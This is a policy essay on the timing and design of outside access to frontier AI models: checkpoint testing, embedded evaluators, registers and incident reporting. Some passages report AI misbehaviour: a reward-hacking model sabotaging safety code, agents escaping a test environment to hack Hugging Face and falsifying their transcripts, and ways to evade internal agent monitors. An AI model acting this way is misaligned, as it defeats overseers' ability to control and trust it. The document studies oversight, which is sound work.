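Companies can predict the results of pre-training well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Those forecasts used small finished models rather than checkpoints of GPT-4, but they explain why Kaplan, who objects to basing a limit on loss, still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training.

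Specific abilities are harder to forecast than loss. The same OpenAI report describes a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. An official extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly. Such surprises matter for safety because a model that solves none of the steps in a weapons task at one checkpoint may solve most of them at a later one.

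Fine-tuning can give some advance warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on a task and found that the ability appeared at a smaller scale than with ordinary prompting. They could sometimes use this pattern to predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If the method also worked on checkpoints, a test on day 30 of the invented timeline could at best help predict the model's abilities on day 120, when the run has used four times as much compute. However, the tasks were standard academic benchmarks, and the models were small by 2026 standards.

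Later checkpoints don't always make better products, either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small open model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. The difference is small, but it means testers can't assume the finished model will score at least as well as an earlier checkpoint.

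Post-training is the largest source of error in forecasting from a base model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason in steps. Most improved results on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The techniques that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. More recently, o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o while pre-training loss hardly changed. Someone testing a base model of that strength in 2024, before reasoning models appeared, would have had no good way to forecast that gain.

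Evaluators who test a model at the end of pre-training have to allow a margin for what post-training will add, and that margin is a guess based on earlier models. Scores on factual knowledge need the smallest margin. If a checkpoint already has extensive knowledge about pathogens, the finished model will too, unless the company removes it. Long tasks with tools need a much larger margin because most of that skill comes from reinforcement learning during post-training.

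A checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning is more informative, and it may show behaviour that is hidden in the finished model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model hints on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. When the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores on other tests also rose sharply. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

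The researchers then applied standard safety training. Afterwards, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. An examiner who saw only the final version, and tested it mainly through chat, could have missed a fault that stood out in earlier checkpoints. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It is still the best technical argument for examining models before training ends.

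### How often to test

The developers' early safety policies set testing intervals in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned a test for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since rewritten these policies.

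The three-month rule addressed a gap left by testing only when raw compute doubles. For the larger run in the table, testing at every doubling from day 30 would put tests on days 30, 60 and 120. Reinforcement learning then adds operations so slowly that the next doubling comes on day 480, more than eight months after public release. That schedule has three tests in the stage when results are least informative and none in the stage when the model learns to do long tasks on its own.

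A calendar rule avoids this problem. A test every 30 days from day 90 would give five tests before public release, on days 90, 120, 150, 180 and 210. However, models can improve much more in some months than in others. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to data on 13 OpenAI models and found that their log-perplexity, another expression of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Six months at the new pace bring as much improvement as three and a half years at the old one. The data come from a single company and a test set built from its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. If the acceleration is real, an interval that seemed cautious in 2025 is now too long.

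Lawmakers could instead require a new test after a measured gain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants perplexity to become a shared measure for safety standards. He proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. His proposal concerns limits on development, but officials could use the same number to decide when to ask for a checkpoint. Companies already track loss continuously, so the measurement would take almost no extra work.

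Loss would work badly as a legal trigger across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed threshold. Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Because loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137 on Anthropic's scale, before the more capable o3.

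A broad capability score handles reinforcement learning better. The method of Ho and colleagues puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests, without assuming anything about how ability grows with compute. If the law required a new examination after every five-point gain, the step from GPT-4o to o1 would have led to three, whereas a trigger based on loss would have led to none. But someone must test the model to learn whether an examination is due. A company could run a cheap set of automated tests on its checkpoints every few days and tell officials about any large gain, with a fixed maximum interval between examinations in case the tests miss something. Officials would then depend on the company's measurements to decide when to examine a model, though they could check those measurements during each examination.

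### Early warning against false alarms

The strongest argument for starting during training is that it leaves more time to prepare. On the invented timeline, a test on day 90 comes 60 days before broad internal use and 105 days before partner release. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days before partner release. With the extra time, a company could strengthen its security before the weights became worth stealing, and the government could warn the operators of power grids or hospitals about the model's new hacking abilities.

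Some dangers also arise in training itself. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan says Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which is riskier. Existing law handles such cases poorly. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but California concluded that the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53.

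But testing a copy of a checkpoint is an indirect way to look for these problems. An environment that rewards cheating is a fault in the company's training setup, and an inspector who could read the environment's code and the logs might find it in an afternoon. Testing the model would reveal the fault only after the model had learned from it.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose developers start 20 large runs in a year, officials test each one five times, and each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless checkpoint as dangerous. Officials should expect about five false alarms. Even if one run produces a dangerous model and the tests catch it, most of the alarms will be false. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a second test, but it can be expensive if it leads officials to halt a run.

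A reassuring result can do more damage than a false alarm. If officials find nothing worrying on day 120 of training, the company may cite that result months later, when reinforcement learning has produced what is in effect a different model. A statute could make results expire after a set gain in capability, but officials would then need very frequent access.

The period before the end of pre-training looks like a poor time to start testing the model itself, because the results need the most adjustment then and the company has the most reason to object. Requiring notice from day 0 or earlier is much easier to justify, because it requires little of the company and lets officials plan. The most useful checkpoints come during reinforcement learning, from day 120 of the timeline, which leaves only 30 days before staff get broad use of the model. If officials had a right to request a checkpoint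 in those 30 days, they could learn most of what a test on day 90 could show, without having to examine every run that a company later abandons.

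## Standing access to the developer instead of a trigger for each model

Triggers based on release dates, the start of internal use or compute thresholds all depend on identifying a moment that a company can blur or shift. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by attaching the duty to the company instead of to each model. Once a developer qualified, outsiders would have continuous access to its models, staff and records, from the planning of a training run until long after release. On the invented timeline, no days of internal use would go unseen, whatever the company decided about the launch. Outsiders could examine a model like Anthropic's Model 2 even if the company never released it.

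The law would still have to specify when a company qualifies, but that question would arise once for each company rather than for each model or fine-tuning run.

### Why regulate the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think frontier AI is much closer to banking than to drugs. American law mostly regulates drugs product by product, because a drug seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks as whole institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous.

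They also describe dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it and builds its own models. Or a company might have one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge. Officials who tested each model separately could pass both, even though someone inside the company could use them together.

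Their argument about incentives applies most directly to triggers. If a law applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to test for it. Warner's 21-day bill has this weakness. A company covered because of its size owes the same access whatever its test results, though the incentive would partly return if officials could also block a model because of those results.

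Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss whom a law should cover but leave open what it should require, and a company-based law could require very little. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it does not give its officials access to models.

### What would qualify a company

The paper's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier. Companies already track their spending, and it changes more slowly than training methods do. Anthropic would qualify even if none of its models crossed a compute threshold.

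The words about planned spending considerably affect when coverage begins. Suppose a new developer spends $200 million in its first year and doubles its spending every year. It plans to spend $1.6 billion in its fourth year, so the sample wording would cover it from January of that year. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act could not cover it until the sixth year, because that tier requires at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, as well as high revenue.

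A spending threshold can also miss a small company that builds a strong model cheaply, such as by distilling someone else's. If training efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, training that takes $600 million of computing today would take about $100 million a year from now. A large company could also meet the threshold by spending $1 billion on mediocre models, and placing a resident team there would waste far more effort than requiring a short form. Lawmakers could let officials add or exempt companies, or use one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, in which the duties apply to a whole company once one of its models crosses a threshold. The hybrid brings back the difficulties of measuring a model, but only for a company's first one.

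### The September call and METR's desks at Anthropic

Private versions of standing access began in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes the essay's three steps: companies would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

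The September text, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), called for "ongoing" access. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

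At the end of September, six companies made part of this a shared pledge by signing voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the summary in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser than Amodei's, since a company could hire an auditor for a few weeks a year and plausibly claim to have kept it.

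On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require some redactions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was done under older terms that included a veto. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

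In a March trial of such access, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic that appeared to come from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and changing one software setting could disguise an agent's traffic as something else. The system also missed helper agents started by a main agent, a bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's remark that the first flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Both flaws were in the monitoring system, so officials who tested only the model would not have found them, however long they spent.

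### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (a safety lab that studies covert misbehaviour by models), Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own accounts.

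| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitors probably to follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
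| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

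If access has a fixed end date, it again matters when it starts. In the invented timeline, six weeks of access starting on day 150 would end on day 192, three days before partner release. Four months of access starting when training does would end at about the same time as pre-training. Pilots of this kind provide better access, but still only for a limited window, and OpenAI decides when it opens. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the two sides have not settled the details.

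Transluce's agreement also forbids its staff to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where standing access should help most. They can examine at least one such model, but the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would therefore learn nothing from this pilot about a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

### Who can redact or delay a report

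Both companies have agreed not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But they keep the right to remove confidential information, which on some subjects is most of the evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example. METR had a high level of access and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

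Anthropic's reason is fair, and the difficulty is hard to avoid. To judge how much AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator has to know which methods produced the gains, and that information would be very valuable to a competitor. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for AI research automation.

At OpenAI, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay is sensible while engineers repair a flaw that attackers could use, but each week of delay also gives the company time to train or adopt another version of the model.

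### Testing the developer's own safety claims

Evaluators with open-ended access still need to decide what to look for. Apollo's answer is to start from what the developer says about its safety and try to prove it wrong. Its pilot at OpenAI examines four claims:

- training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
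- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim needs evidence from a different part of a model's development or use. The first depends on training environments and checkpoints, and the third on records of everyday work inside the company. The claims also support one another. If the fourth is false, clean records are weak evidence for the third, because a model could have attempted something without leaving readable traces of its reasoning.

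A post listed under Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* calls for outsiders to assess whole training runs, or at least to verify developers' claims about them. An assessor would look at intermediate checkpoints, reward signals, training data and how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

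This method gives the evaluator a definite task and makes failure easy to see. But the developer writes the claims, so a cautious company could pass easily by promising little, while a more ambitious one failed. If access became compulsory, lawmakers could prevent this by listing the claims every qualifying company must make and support.

### How to design a permanent presence

Charnock and colleagues propose that, for now, embedded evaluators cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. Evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. They could ask for more, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce can ask for more access but the company simply decides, although Transluce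 will report which requests OpenAI declined.

The paper favours a continuous presence because internal systems change too fast for a periodic review to stay accurate. Fixed visits also tend to be too short. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to investigate on site for two days but needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help with the analysis. They could not query the model involved. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the record differ from what they had done. A resident team would at least have known the systems beforehand and might already have had the access agreements in place.

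The paper also considers how to time visits where continuous presence isn't yet possible. A company can prepare for a scheduled review. Reviews that follow an event, such as a jump in capability or a new set of permissions, take place when the risk has changed, but they depend on the company noticing the event and reporting it honestly. Unannounced visits let reviewers see ordinary conditions, but security and staff are hard to arrange at short notice. Charnock and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews with extra ones after important events, but only as an interim step towards continuous access.

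They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the company and editorial control for the evaluator. A serious finding would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if the response was inadequate, and in exceptional cases to the government. They doubt companies will readily agree to government reporting while the arrangement is voluntary.

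### Making the presence compulsory or governmental

Whether access is mandatory is a separate question from whether government officials are the ones who get it. A law could require companies to host private evaluators, or officials could work at a company that invited them.

Amodei's outline for legislation in November appears to be of the first kind. It has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (the loop in which models build ever better successors without people), and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models, a duty that can wait until release. A speed limit on self-improvement can't wait that long, because self-improvement happens inside the company and may be over before any launch. In his September essay, Amodei had already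 called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He therefore gives a reason for access to begin before release, though the evaluators he had in mind in September were independent organisations such as METR.

Making access compulsory would mainly remove the developer's control over whether it continues. Today Anthropic could end METR's access, and OpenAI could decline to renew its pilots. Voluntary access also puts the companies that grant it at a disadvantage. Evaluators' findings can damage a company's reputation, and a court can order the company to disclose them, as an American court did with a consultant's report on a breach at the bank Capital One. A company that admits no evaluators avoids both risks. If every qualifying company had to take part, cooperation would no longer be a disadvantage.

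Officials placed inside a developer could read what METR had to leave out of its public report and compare it with secret intelligence. They could also compare companies with one another, provided the law protected each company's secrets. But the government could act on what they found, so engineers who remember the Commerce Department's June directive might be slow to tell a resident official about a near miss. Charnock and colleagues warn that even with private evaluators, staff may censor themselves or move discussions elsewhere.

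A mixed arrangement would keep some of the candour. The state would require access and set standards for evaluators, private teams would do the daily work, and officials would receive the serious findings unredacted. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are fairly close to this. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California is moving in the same direction. In September Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers.

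### Independence, secrets and staff

Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside because of conflicts of interest if the law required its staff to be as independent as financial auditors.

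METR's record is a partial answer, since METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's monitoring and questioned the company's conclusion about the pace of its research. Rules can reduce the remaining risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other compensation. Even with these safeguards, only a law can settle the point about authority.

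Companies, by contrast, worry that outsiders will see too much. A resident evaluator overhears conversations and notices systems unrelated to the assessment. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

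On-site access can be safer than handing over a model's weights. Evaluators can work on company laptops, with their activity logged, and take no files home. Warner's 21-day bill would instead require the company to hand over the weights of every covered model, which creates another copy that someone could steal. Stationing evaluators at the company permanently exposes more of its knowledge to a few people, but it can keep the most valuable files in one place.

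Staffing is the hardest objection to answer. If each of Ball and Ramakrishnan's five to ten companies had a team of six, the country would need 30 to 60 evaluators. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $9 million to $18 million a year, while CAISI's whole annual budget is about $10 million. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but money can't quickly produce experienced people, and few organisations can do this work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

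Six people also can't watch several thousand employees and their agents, so they would need a way to choose what to examine each week. They could use the events considered as triggers in earlier sections, such as a new permission, a jump in test scores or the start of a large training run. A badly chosen signal would do less harm than a badly chosen legal trigger, because evaluators who missed the start of internal use on day 150 would still be in the building the next day.

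## How a government would learn that a trigger has been reached

A training run or the start of internal use, unlike a public release, leaves almost all its evidence in the company's own records. A law that begins access at either point therefore needs a way for officials to learn that the point has been reached. Resident evaluators would probably know, but few companies have them.

### The circularity problem

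According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator usually first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels the company to disclose information, assesses compliance and enforces the law. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To show that the law covers a company, it needs to know how much computing power a training run used, what the model can do, or whether staff are working with it. But it may compel the company to disclose those facts only after doing so.

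Kwon and Casper think a company could run a highly capable internal model for years in breach of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Officials would find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

This circularity is less of a problem with famous companies. Officials already know that OpenAI trains frontier models, but they do not know which model to ask for, or when. Anthropic was obviously a frontier developer in July 2026, yet outsiders did not know that Model 2 existed. With an obscure, well-funded start-up that has no product, officials might not even know whom to ask.

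### Registers and periodic reports

New York has the most direct way of finding out which companies to ask. Under the RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies California's law covers.

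Officials could probably find any well-known company that had failed to file by checking the register against product launches, company accounts and news of large chip purchases. But a company with no product and no operations in New York could lawfully stay off the register. The register also lists developers, not models, so a company that filed in January 2027 could build three internal models before its renewal in January 2029 without any of them appearing there.

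The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk come closer to revealing individual models, though officials don't see the data behind them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. A company could also truthfully describe a whole family of models in general terms to avoid drawing attention to a new one.

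Officials can check the summaries against the dates that companies sometimes publish when they announce a model, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. If a March summary described a model as in limited testing, and an April system card showed that all staff had had access since February, officials would have good reason to ask questions. Outsiders can't make that comparison, because California's *SB 53* exempts the summaries, along with incident and whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law. If the company never releases the model, there may be no later document to compare.

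### Incident reports

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must note whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a state could first learn of an unreleased model from an incident report. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

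Mandatory reporting has so far done little to reveal incidents. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already required reports at the time. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but California considered the hack below its own reporting threshold.

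A short deadline also helps only if the company notices the incident. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident in its own logs. If the clock starts at discovery, a company can search its logs badly and still meet every deadline. It can also avoid reporting an incident by classifying it as minor. Outside victims provide some check on this, but there may be none if the damage occurs on the company's own machines.

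GovAI wants the duty to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would encourage companies to report early and candidly. The rule on preserving data would probably help detection most, because an inspector could later search the logs for something the company had missed. Even a perfect incident system, though, would miss a model that speeds up research without causing any accident.

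### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell officials about a model before anything has gone wrong, without waiting for the company to report it. The September coalition letter to Senate leaders, which ARI signed, cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as one reason for binding rules.

California's whistleblower protections are narrow. Kwon and Casper quote the law as covering employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of the safety team who learns that staff are using an untested model is probably covered, but an engineer who loads that model onto several thousand chips may know more about it and have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

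Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates on each investigation. This helps managers learn of a problem but doesn't by itself inform the state. A company that wanted to avoid disclosures could limit knowledge of a project to a small group and keep the safety team out of it, leaving few protected people with anything to report. Officials would also need a way to corroborate what an employee told them, such as the power to demand the model's access records.

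### Cloud and data-centre operators

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips for months. If a company other than the developer houses, powers and cools them, that company could tell the government about the run, so the government wouldn't have to rely on the developer to report it. In a 2023 paper listed by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government ensure compute providers run "Know-Your-Customer" schemes, similar to the identity checks that banks perform.

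An operator knows who rents the chips, how many they rent and for how long. The larger hypothetical run from the section on training performs 1.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that, the run uses about 43,000 chips for 120 days. An operator could estimate the run's total operations reasonably well from its bills and electricity meters, without looking at the customer's data.

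The 2023 executive order on AI required reports on large computing clusters as well as on training. Owners had to report the location and capacity of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The cluster in this example has a maximum of about 4.3 × 10^19, less than half the threshold, so its owner would not have had to report it.

Reports from operators have several weaknesses. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so the operator and the developer are the same company. A developer that rents chips could split a run across four operators. Each would see 4.5 × 10^25 operations and might conclude that the run was below a threshold of 10^26. Splitting a run makes training slower and harder, but a developer might accept that to avoid attention. It could also rent chips in a country without the rule.

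Operators would be much less useful for detecting internal use, because from outside it looks like ordinary customer traffic. In the earlier example, 3,000 employees and their agents use 30 billion tokens a day. For a model with a trillion weights, this takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 4% of the training run's daily total.

### Records of model hashes

An inspector could use a register of model hashes, like the one in Anna Wang's waiting-period proposal, to check whether the company has filed the version its staff are using. Kwon and Casper suggest a broader version, in which companies keep auditable records of evaluations, incidents and changes to their systems, and regulators periodically inspect those records.

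The register is of little use without inspections, but a modest sample can be enough. If 5% of the machines that serve staff run an unlisted version, checking 59 machines at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the inspector has to choose the machines from a complete inventory, which only the company may be able to supply. Data-centre operators could help by confirming how many machines there are.

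Also, a matching hash shows only that the main weights are unchanged. A company can make a model far more useful without changing those weights, by giving it new tools, a memory or more computing time for each answer.

### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The proposal fits the group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which argues that there is no transparency if only developers can judge whether standards keep up with the most advanced models.

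Such a duty could reveal even a model that a company has never announced, because the company could not accurately describe how it automates its research without disclosing that a model does the work. Officials could then ask for access to the model. The disclosure would also cover the use that matters most for AI research automation, which the other sources barely address.

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* similarly recommends that Congress require companies by law to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. The Governor of California included transparency into automated AI research in the November recommendations. Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. According to Barrett's *AI is now building its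 own successor* (2026), two leading developers did so in the same week of September.

The hard part is deciding what a company must count. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and whether it matters if the agent also runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is discussing a ban, where a wrong answer could stop useful work. A disclosure rule can use a much broader definition, because including too much would only make the report longer. It could require figures that the company's systems already record, such as how many experiments agents launched without human approval. An inspector could compare those figures with the logs, whereas a general statement that AI "assists" researchers would be almost impossible to check.

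### How small changes add up

Even if officials know about a model, it may change a great deal before they hear about it again. California and New York require each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each company sets its own threshold for disclosing updates.

Suppose a company sends its quarterly summary on 5 January, describing an internal coding model that scores 50 on the company's test of research tasks. Under the company's framework, an update is material if it adds at least five points to the previous version's score. The company then updates the model every two weeks.

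| Date | Change | Score | Gain on previous version | Gain on last reported version, if a five-point gain required a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Fine-tuning on the company's code | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 February | Access to the experiment database | 56 | 3 | 6 (report due) |
| 16 February | More computing power for each answer | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 March | Several copies work together | 63 | 3 | 7 (report due) |
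| 16 March | Permission to launch small training runs | 67 | 4 | 4 |

By the next summary, on 5 April, the model has gained 17 points, more than three times the company's limit. No single update added as much as five points, so the company can truthfully say that it made no material change. If it had to compare each version with the last one it reported, it would have notified officials on 2 February and again on 2 March.

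Only the first change altered the weights, so a hash register would have missed the other four. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for reviewing developers instead of individual models, since a system's abilities come from the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses.

The EU's Code of Practice is better on paper because it lists access to additional tools and increased inference compute as reasons to update a Model Report. Those reasons would cover at least the changes on 2 and 16 February. But a company has no such report to update for a purely internal model, and for other models it still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

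Measuring from the last reported version would count gains that build up over several updates, but the company would still choose the test. It could choose one on which the model already scores near the maximum, and then no later version could score five points higher. Lawmakers could have officials choose the test. They could also require a report after certain events regardless of the score, such as when the company gives the model permission to launch training runs.

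### What Carnegie found in California

The Carnegie Endowment's November study calls California's approach "trust but verify". Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues regard it as a critical first step but think the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also want the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

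The Carnegie study is gentler than Kwon and Casper, who argue that the state can't independently check what companies tell it. That is partly because the study is a guide to making the law work. In practice the state can penalise violations it discovers, but it has few ways to discover them.

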